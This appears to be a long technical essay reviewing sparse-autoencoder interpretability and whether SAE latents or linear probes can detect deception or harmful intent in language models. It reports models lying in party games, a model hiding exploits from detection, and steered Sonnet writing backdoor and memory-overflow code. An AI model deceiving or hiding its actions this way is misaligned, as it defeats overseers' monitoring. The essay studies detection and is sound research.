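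### Splitting, absorption and combined latents

A larger dictionary can split one latent from a smaller dictionary into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. In the 1-million-latent Sonnet dictionary, one latent responded to San Francisco. The researchers found two related latents in the 4-million dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34-million dictionary. If the number of latents for a subject depends on the size of the dictionary, there may be no single answer to how many features the model has.

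In feature absorption, a general latent stays off on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent has absorbed that part of the feature. An SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". On "lion", the general latent may stay off because the specific latent's direction also encodes the first letter. Someone who checked only the general latent would wrongly conclude that the word did not start with L. Similarly, a latent labelled "threats" could stay off during blackmail if a separate blackmail latent had absorbed that case. Enumerative safety requires treating an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against this inference in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

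In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find the basic units of a model's representations. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete, and if its units are atomic, meaning they do not break down into simpler ones. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2.

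"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method it calls stitching. If a latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller SAE already has the information, the reconstruction gets worse because that information is counted twice. The paper reports many latents of both kinds. The larger dictionaries rearranged some of what the smaller ones had captured, but they also added information the smaller ones had missed, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

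Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts often resembled latents from smaller SAEs.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to learn latents for combinations of features. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with room for nine can instead learn one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one. If "blue" and "square" have directions at right angles and are both active with strength 1, two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them needs a strength of √2 to give the same reconstruction,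 so its penalty is about 1.41λ. The combined latent has this lower penalty even if the model always treats colour and shape separately.

This shows that making SAEs larger is unlikely to find a language model's basic units, but not that such units don't exist. Leask and colleagues said they were uncertain whether they do, and recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. The choice of units matters more for a guarantee than for a screen, which can work with arbitrary units. To give a guarantee, an auditor has to judge whether each entry is dangerous, and "Einstein" and "scientist" may get different answers.

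### Two runs, two lists

Training an SAE starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If SAEs recover the features a model really uses, changing the seed should make little difference to the features they learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this assumption and connected it to the hope of enumerating all features.

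They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. An algorithm then matched each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Similarity was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A latent counted as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 for both the direction it reads and the direction it writes. This threshold, an angle of up to about 45 degrees, is demanding in a space with thousands of dimensions, because unrelated directions there are nearly always close to right angles.

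Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents each, shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the share of latents that had a counterpart in another SAE. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

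The unmatched latents had lower label scores on average, but some scored very well. One responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest match in the other SAE was almost unrelated. An auditor who trains one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that another run would have found. The overlap also fell as the dictionaries grew, though one would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries were converging on the true list of features.

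These figures depend on the type of SAE. Most SAEs in the study used TopK. SAEs with the original design, a ReLU and an L1 penalty, had more latents in common, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of latents were shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable account of this instability. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent in one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Roughly half the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation and capital letters. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and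 the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

Much of the disagreement between runs may arise because they divide the same space along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 of the 100 true features pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the same plane, but the latents for the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents from different runs occupied similar regions of activation space.

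This partly restores the case for SAEs as a description of a model's activations. It helps an auditor less, because the auditor reads individual labels, which change from run to run. The shared region in GPT-2 was also large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the whole layer's, so knowing the region narrows the search only a little. The measure of importance was an average over ordinary text, so a latent that matters greatly in one conversation in a million would look unimportant.

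### What a good label proves

Premise 3 requires correct labels, and automated interpretation is the only practical way to produce millions of them. Gao and colleagues note that the original scoring method mostly rewards a label for including the cases in which a unit is active and hardly penalises it for including others. For example, one unit in an earlier study was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every use of "stop" still scored well. They expected the problem to worsen as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

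For ruling out a behavior, a latent's failure to activate when its concept is present matters more than its activating when the concept is absent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports good evidence that a few selected latents were specific, meaning that the concept was nearly always present when the latent was strongly active. Sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent activates when its concept is present, was harder to measure. An auditor needs sensitivity to infer from an inactive "lying" latent that a model is not lying. High specificity only supports inferring that a concept is present when its latent is strongly active.

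Even an accurate label may describe the text instead of anything the model has learned, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in a study of random transformers. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They randomised all the weights in some versions and kept the trained word embeddings in another. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the model received a different input each time a word appeared.

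A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. Using only the label, it then predicted whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were the ones on which the latent was active. The trained and random models scored about equally well, and both did far better than the control.

One possible explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. If an input vector is a combination of a few features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few features stay active. Heap and colleagues showed with small examples that random networks could preserve or strengthen this structure, but they did not settle which effect explains their results.

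They did find that latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts. In random models, latents mostly continued to respond to one token or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the large set of stable latents in GPT-2 almost disappeared when they randomised the model's weights. So SAEs do pick up something that training puts into a model, but the standard label scores don't measure it.

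In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) again used artificial data, where the true features are known. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. That is 32 times as many features as dimensions, compared with twice as many in the 2022 demonstration by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. The researchers gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and set how many would activate, an advantage that nobody has with a real model.

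In a test of four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data, all four explained about 71% of the variance when some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, though those three still explained about two thirds of the variance. These percentages may not carry over to language models, because the artificial features were independent of one another and real ones are not.

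Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while preventing parts of them from learning. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In a softer version, each direction could move, but only while its cosine similarity to its starting point remained at least 0.8. A third version fixed the encoder instead. The softer version scored nearly as well as normal SAEs:

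| Measure | Normal SAE | Directions kept near random values |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a latent for a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A direction kept "near random" can still learn a good deal. If it has length 1 and a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, it can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which is 36% of its squared length. That is a strong signal in a space with thousands of dimensions. When the directions could not move at all, the variance explained fell to 0.58. The near-random result still weakens these scores as evidence that a dictionary contains the model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the scores, not as a rejection of SAEs.

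### Neurons instead of latents

The case for SAEs began with the claim that neurons are too hard to interpret, which the Sonnet study supported in 2024. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the latent above 0.3. Automated labels also predicted the activity of 100 random latents significantly better than that of 100 random neurons. The researchers inspected 50 random neurons by hand and found that each typically became active in several unrelated contexts.

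In the essay that thezvi quotes, Nick Cammarata disputes the standard explanation of such neurons. His objection alone does not make them readable, but it raises the question of what an auditor would gain if most neurons in a large model proved understandable.

Using neurons instead of dictionary features would remove some of the obstacles to a complete list. Neurons are part of the model, so there is no dictionary size or random seed to choose and no reconstruction error. There are also far fewer of them. Llama 3 8B has about 460,000 neurons, which a person spending 30 seconds on each could review in about two working years. One large dictionary covering a single layer would take much longer.

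A list of neurons would still have gaps. A neuron with one main meaning may have others, which might be the ones an auditor cares about. The list would also leave out the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

### Better dictionaries and more modest uses

One reply to these results is that they concern particular designs, and designs have improved. Gated SAEs counter the L1 penalty's weakening of latent activations by deciding separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold. TopK removes the penalty altogether. These changes improve the balance between sparsity and accuracy, but an improvement in one respect can cost something in another. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2:

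| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

They also made TopK dictionaries more stable by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, building a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often and training it briefly. The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. This method should make the list more reproducible, but it does so partly by discarding latents that only one run found, so it doesn't make the list more complete.

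Other designs aim for completeness by sampling more text about rare concepts, or for richer structure by looking for groups of directions or curved surfaces. Their success can depend on assumptions that nobody can check in a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 known features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 latents active at a time, but only 23.4% with 50. Another method recovered all the features when its settings covered the full range of their frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. Researchers can see which setting is right when the data is artificial, but for a real model they would need to know how common its features are, which is part of what they want to find out.

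The other reply is that many uses of SAEs don't need a complete list. Paulo and Belrose consider a dictionary a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not an exhaustive list of what the model uses. For example, one latent in the smallest Sonnet dictionary became active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also responded to division by zero. Strengthening it on correct code made Sonnet produce an error message for a nonexistent bug, and suppressing it on faulty code made Sonnet predict the output the code would have given without the bug. The researchers who studied this latent learned this without knowing what the million other latents did. They also suspected that Sonnet has many more features for other kinds of errors, so code may still contain a bug when this latent is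 inactive.

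## Deception features: what was found in 2024 and what it showed

A latent that reliably showed when a model was lying would be valuable even in a very incomplete dictionary, because an auditor could watch that one latent and ignore the rest. Anthropic seemed to have found candidates in May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* described latents for deception, secrecy and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. Raising the activations of some of these latents changed how Sonnet behaved. Whether this brought deception detection any closer depends on what "deception feature" means.

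### Four meanings of "deception feature"

People have used the term, or could use it, for latents that do quite different things:

- A latent may be active on text about deceit. For example, it is active while a model gives an honest summary of a novel about a con man.
- A latent may be active when the model judges that someone else is deceiving. A user pastes in an email that claims to come from a bank, and the model recognises a fraud, although the email never mentions deceit.
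- A latent may make the model deceive when researchers raise it. A model that would normally admit to failing a task claims success once they strengthen the latent.
- A latent may be active when the model itself deliberately deceives. A coding assistant that knows it never ran the tests tells the user that they all passed, and the latent is active as it writes this.

Only the latent in the coding example could detect deception, and only if it stayed inactive when the model was honest, including when the model talked honestly about lies. A test therefore has to vary the text's topic and the model's honesty separately. If every lie in the test came from a story about spies, a latent that responds to deceit as a topic would appear to detect lying.

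One latent can fit several of these descriptions. Anthropic's public summary of the Sonnet work, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), describes a latent that is active when Claude reads a scam email and presumably helps it warn the user. Increasing the latent's activation made Claude write a scam email.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) defines deception features by their effect on the model's replies. Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they predict a layer's output from its input. The study used prompts in which a model could reveal a secret key, and classed every reply that withheld the key as deceptive. It counted a latent as one of its 112 "deception features" if strengthening or reversing the latent's activation changed how a reply was classed. This rule would also include a latent that makes the model refuse openly, which is not deception.

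TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos*, a 2026 news report, describes a possible case of a model's own deception. Anthropic found signals for "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" inside a model that had attempted exploits and designed a clean-up to avoid detection. Such signals would count as detecting deception only if they were rare when the model does honest work that involves concealment, such as reviewing malware.

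### How Anthropic searched

The researchers who studied Sonnet looked for latents mainly with targeted prompts, but many of the latents these prompts activated responded only to punctuation or single words. They therefore often used sets of prompts, kept the latents active on all of them, and discarded those also active on contrasting prompts. Claude models wrote some of the prompts, for example about AIs pretending to be good.

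The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the latents' activations for secure and vulnerable programs to find a latent for unsafe code. They looked at latents whose directions were close to that of a latent they found interesting, and at latents with a large estimated effect on the next token. For example, when someone asked Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the latent that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general one for harmful content.

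Prompts about deceit are a good way to find latents for deceit as a topic, but they are less likely to reveal a latent for the model's own deception, because a model can process text about AIs pretending to be good without deceiving anyone itself. The SAEs' training text and the example texts that the researchers used to interpret the latents also contained no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with its users.

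An appendix lists ten latents under "Deception and social manipulation", with descriptions written mostly by Claude. They include "People pretending to do things or lying about what they have done" and "Getting close to someone for some ulterior motive". None of the descriptions mentions Sonnet or any other AI, and one is just for text that expresses an opinion.

Another of the ten features is called "treacherous turns" in the main text and "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event" in the appendix. In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to turn on people. The appendix name better fits the passages that activated the feature most strongly, which concern a bait-and-switch in a company takeover, platforms that bring in adverts once they dominate a market, and a prosecutor who may go back on a promise.

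### What steering did

To steer Sonnet, the researchers fixed, or "clamped", one latent at a chosen value on every token and left the reconstruction error unchanged. They measured the value in multiples of the latent's highest activation on the SAE's training text. These are some of the results:

| Latent | Typical text that activates it | Value | Effect on Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities | 5× | Writes a program with a security flaw |
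| Secrecy | Covert operations, anonymous giving | 5× | Plans to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Sycophantic praise | Lavish compliments to rulers | 5× | Flatters a user who has made a false claim |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender gaps in professions | 5× | Assumes that a nurse is a woman and explains why |
| Scam emails | Fraudulent requests for money | 10× | Writes an email asking for $1,000,000 |
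| Hatred and slurs | Abusive language | 20× | Alternates between racist abuse and self-hatred |

Raising the activation of a latent for backdoors made Sonnet write code that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it, with a variable named "socket_backdoor". The researchers also found latents for self-improving AI, for manipulation, and for biding one's time while hiding one's strength. They reported that steering with latents in this group, which includes secrecy and treacherous turns, seemed to induce matching behaviour, but the only example they described was secrecy.

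In the unsafe-code example, Sonnet was completing a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!" into a new block of memory. The text has 13 characters, and C adds an end marker, so the copy needs 14 bytes. Ordinary Sonnet reserved 14 and released them afterwards. With the latent set to five times its maximum, Sonnet reserved only 13, so the copy ran one byte past the end of the block, and it never released the memory. Such overflows can let an attacker take control of a program. The result doesn't show whether the steered model was sabotaging the code or imitating a careless programmer.

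In the flattery example, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, Sonnet replied that the saying was old and well known. With the sycophantic-praise latent set to five times its maximum, Sonnet treated the saying as new, praised it, and called the user an unmatched genius. The steered reply was false, and Anthropic's summary calls it "flowery deception". But the researchers caused this falsehood rather than detecting one that Sonnet had produced on its own.

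"Scaling Monosemanticity" came closest to detecting deception in a case study that asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet replied that it had, though it cannot forget a word that is still in the conversation. One of the latents active just before that reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers clamped it at twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

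In this case the untruth was Sonnet's own, and the researchers noticed a latent that they might not have thought to look for. But this is evidence from only one prompt. Sonnet may have been following a conversational convention, or may have been wrong about its own abilities, in which case it was not deliberately deceiving anyone. The latent also responds to people in stories who face hard choices. The case study did not measure how often the latent is active when Sonnet lies or how often it is active when Sonnet is honest, and both rates are needed to use it as a detector.

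The researchers also checked whether they needed a dictionary for this kind of steering. For each of seven concepts, they built a steering direction from one or two examples by subtracting average activations. These directions worked about as well as the latents for two concepts and failed for the other five, including secrecy and sycophancy. The researchers cautioned that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

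### The warnings and open questions

*Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying to support its warning about the mere existence of such latents. Like the *Toy Models* footnote, it treats these latents as unsurprising in a model trained on varied text. Anthropic's researchers wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seemed plausibly useful.

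One of their experiments shows how a list of active latents can mislead. They asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and removed the latents that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining latents included one for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, one for being trapped, and one for people who say "I'm fine" insincerely. An auditor might take the last as a sign that Sonnet was hiding its feelings. The researchers pointed out that there could be mundane explanations. For instance, a latent about harmful AI might be active when a model explains that its training was meant to make it harmless.

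They thought the more interesting question was when these latents activate, and listed seven things to study:

- which latents activate on words that refer to Claude's own identity
- which must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- which activate when people ask about its goals and values
- which activate during jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards
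- which activate in a model trained to be a sleeper agent
- which activate when people ask about its subjective experience
- whether latents can reveal that further training has made bad behaviour more likely

The question about sleeper agents is the closest to deception detection, because researchers who build a sleeper agent know its trigger and therefore when it should misbehave.

The researchers also named two ways they might be misled. Different dictionaries might group concepts related to dishonesty differently, which could change the results, and a latent's effects might not match what its activations suggest. They had seen no evidence of either problem.

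"Scaling Monosemanticity" gave a reason to hope that latents for a topic would also respond to actual instances of it. Its unsafe-code latent was active both on discussions of security flaws and on programs that contained them. If deception works the same way, latents in an SAE trained on text that discusses deception might respond when a model deceives. But a security flaw is in the code that the model reads, while a lie can be worded exactly like an honest mistake and differ only in what the model knows and intends.

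### Why steering is not detection

Anthropic's researchers called their steering results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations matched how the model used its features. The results are some evidence of this, since they rule out the possibility that the latents respond to a topic but have no effect on the model. The researchers based their labels on texts where the latents were active, and the labels correctly predicted the effect of raising the latents in contexts where they had been inactive.

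A little algebra shows what is missing. Let x be the model's activation vector, and let latent i have activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ. Clamping the latent at the value c changes only its own term in the reconstruction, so the model continues with

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

If the latent was inactive, fᵢ is zero and the change is c·dᵢ. The effect then depends on how later layers respond to a change in that direction. Detection depends on whether fᵢ rises above zero when the model deceives without steering, which a steering experiment doesn't measure.

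Suppose a model lies whenever a₁ + a₂ is greater than 1, where a₁ is the strength of a feature for playing a con man and a₂ is the strength of a feature for avoiding blame. When the model lies unprompted, a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 2. Raising a₁ to 5 would make the model lie every time, so the con man feature would look like the deception feature, but a monitor that measured only a₁ would miss every unprompted lie.

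A more informative test would be to suppress the latent when the model deceives on its own. In the example, setting a₁ to zero would change nothing, while setting a₂ to zero would stop the lie. Even this test can mislead, because the model may have another way of producing the same lie, or suppression may damage something else that the reply depends on.

Another problem is that Anthropic's researchers usually had to set latents outside the range seen on the SAE's training text to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related latents normally activate together and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum in that range, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Setting a latent to five times its maximum may therefore put the model in a state it never reaches without steering.

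*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) measured a gap between steering and detection in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using ordinary linear directions instead of SAE latents. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to. The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt. Adding the direction from instructed deception on incentive-only prompts raised the average fabrication score, as rated by an AI judge, from 6 to 85 out of 100.

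Yet at that same token, a probe trained on unprompted deception barely predicted which replies would be deceptive. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on deceptive and on honest cases, was 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the tokens of the reply itself, a probe reached 93%. Whether a reply will be deceptive may not be determined until the model starts writing it, which would explain the low accuracy at the earlier token. The result shows that deception can be hard to detect at a token where it is easy to cause, though Luikham tested only one model, on scenarios that another AI had written.

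### What a search by label can miss

An auditor looking for deception in a dictionary of millions of latents will probably search the labels for words such as "lying". This search finds latents that, in ordinary text, activate most strongly on passages about lying. In the forgetting case, the search would have missed the latent for internal conflict. Feature splitting may also divide deception among many narrow latents. If 20 latents each covered a different twentieth of a model's lies, an auditor who watched only one would miss 95% of the lies, even if that latent activated on every lie in its share.

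In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE latents that activate when a model lies. They wrote a transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know which side it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. In an open Google model with public SAEs, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive during the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

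DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a party game by steering more than 100 latents related to deception, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs, although the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas. The researchers could not tell whether the labels were wrong or the model's lying did not correspond to individual latents at all. In either case, an auditor who relied on the labels would have missed most of the lies. The work is preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models, and bluffing in a party game may differ from deceiving a user in earnest.

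### How Anthropic and the press described the finding

Anthropic's public summary makes slightly stronger claims than the paper. It says that steering "validates" that the features causally shape behaviour, and that they are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. But near the end, it says that knowing a model's representations doesn't tell us how the model uses them. It also says that monitoring for deception "might be possible", and that the sycophancy latent means only that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

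TIME called the result a breakthrough and compared the technique to scanning a brain. After describing steering, it raised the fear that an AI could deceive its creators and hide its abilities, which talking to the model may not reveal. Chris Olah told the magazine that if researchers could really understand models, which would require a lot of progress, they might be able to say whether the models are safe or "just appear safe." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the interventions suggested a start on something like an X-ray or MRI of a model. TIME also reported that nobody yet knew whether manipulating these features could reliably make a model safer.

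The New York Times account, reprinted in Deccan Herald as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, was more careful about deception. It described some features as "linked to" abstract concepts such as deception, and used flattery as its example of steering. It also quoted Jacob Andreas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had reviewed a summary of the research and expected that understanding models would "let us recognise when things are about to go wrong". Andreas was making a prediction about the field, but a reader could easily think he was describing what the new latents could do.

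Accounts for professional readers also varied. Fedor Ryzhenkov and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, based an explainer on notes they had used in discussions with policymakers. They wrote that Anthropic had found parts of the model that "correlate with" properties of language, including lies, and they concentrated on steering as a way to control models. Data Privacy and Security Insider ran the headline *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024), although Anthropic's researchers had not audited Sonnet or tested whether their latents would help anyone audit it. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for businesses, described two possibilities for the future: techniques that would "warn about models that are being deceptive" and an audit trail showing how a model had arrived at a particular output.

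## Detecting deception and harmful intent: sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

An auditor who doesn't trust the labels on latents can use a classifier to select which latents to watch, based on whose activations differ most between examples of honest and deceptive replies. But anyone with such examples could also train a linear probe directly on the model's activations, without an SAE. Since early 2025, several groups have compared the two approaches.

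### Why latents might make better detectors

A linear probe has a weight for every dimension of the activations, whereas an SAE probe has weights for only a few chosen latents:

linear probe: score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

SAE probe: score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₖfₖ

The number of dimensions, n, is usually in the thousands, while k may be as low as 1. A linear probe therefore usually has thousands of weights, and it can use any accidental difference between the two sets of training examples. If all the harmful requests are commands and many of the harmless ones are questions, the probe may partly learn to detect question marks, and then miss a harmful request phrased as a question. An SAE probe that used only a latent for requests to hurt people could not make this mistake.

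SAE probes should therefore outperform linear probes on inputs unlike the training examples, even if linear probes do better on familiar ones. This would matter for safety because developers can't train probes on jailbreaks that don't exist yet or on lies from future models.

### Harmful intent behind new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this prediction on Gemma 2 9B, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already help with some practical task. They chose detecting a user's harmful intent, even when a jailbreak disguises it.

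Their training set of 4,046 prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. They added four jailbreaks to harmful requests. They also created difficult harmless examples by adding an instruction that changed what the user wanted, such as asking how many words a harmful text contained. The final test set of 3,850 prompts used other collections of requests, two jailbreaks absent from training, and new harmless instructions, such as asking for synonyms.

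The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. The best single latent always scored lower, though sometimes only slightly. SAE probes with several latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred to new ones less well than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The researchers suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because they were trained on ordinary text instead of conversations. Further training on conversations helped but didn't close the gap. The SAEs' reconstructions also lacked some of the useful information. A linear probe trained on the original SAEs' reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on new prompts, where the SAEs were supposed to help.

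The linear probe left almost no room for improvement, so this task could show SAEs doing worse than the probe but not much better. It is also unclear why the SAEs did worse. Gemma may have a feature for harmful intent that the SAEs failed to learn, or it may have no such feature, in which case the linear probe was combining many weaker signals.

SAEs did help the team prepare the data. One of the latents that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only Alpaca contained questions. They corrected such differences before comparing the probes, so the linear probe benefited too.

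### The decision to move away from SAEs

The DeepMind team announced that it would lower the priority of SAE research, at least in the short term. The harmful-intent result alone would not have led to this decision, but other groups had reported similar disappointments when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and most successes came from narrow or contrived tasks. The team also cited known flaws, such as latents that often fail to activate when their concept is present. It thought the field had somewhat overinvested in SAEs. It planned to study differences between versions of a model, models deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering.

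The researchers still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said it was hard to tell which flaws later designs could fix.

In the comments, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiment had not really tested SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they do not, the result counts against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular. He would have preferred a test in which people read the labels and decide which latents the classifier may use.

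Neel Nanda, who leads the team, replied that he would have been content if SAEs had come a close second, but he thought a large gap meant they had not found the right concepts. He also thought that if SAEs were to be justified by their practical value, failing at an important practical task had to count against them. Both points seem right. The experiment is weak evidence about whether SAE latents match a model's real features, but good evidence about which detector a company should use.

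Marks thought that interpretability would be most useful when people know what they want to remove or detect but can't collect data that isolates it. He had worked on a classifier that was meant to predict people's professions from their biographies but also relied on their gender. His team removed the gender-related latents without needing any data that separated gender from profession. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since been found to work well too. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, because people could put a lot of effort into creating the missing data.

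### A test on 113 datasets

Any one task might be a bad fit for SAEs, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113, most of them unrelated to safety. The tasks included classifying whether a headline had run on the front page, whether a name belonged to a basketball player, and whether one sentence followed logically from another. The study is not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

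Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five ordinary kinds of classifier trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. To imitate a researcher choosing a tool, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, then scored it on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. When training data was plentiful and balanced, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the choice of methods slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

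The researchers then made the tasks harder, hoping to find conditions that favoured SAEs. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. None of this gave SAE probes an overall advantage. Eight newer and older SAE designs, tested on a smaller model, showed no statistically significant trend towards better probes.

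SAE probes also often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on eight datasets whose test inputs differed from the training inputs. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a latent labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. When they tried the phrase on its own in 15 other languages, the latent was less active than in English, and in French it was completely inactive. A human reader would have approved the latent based on its label. A latent labelled as responding to lies could similarly respond to the kinds of lies in the training text but miss others.

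Kantamneni and colleagues ran a test close to the one Marks wanted. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task, then removed the least relevant. This improved performance on changed inputs by 0.02 and 0.05 in two of the three tasks they examined, but the probes had lost much more than that when the inputs changed.

Kantamneni and colleagues also explained why Anthropic researchers had found in 2024 that SAE probes were slightly better than linear probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Those SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while most ordinary probes use only the last token. When Kantamneni's team applied the same method to 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines included a probe that could learn which tokens to use.

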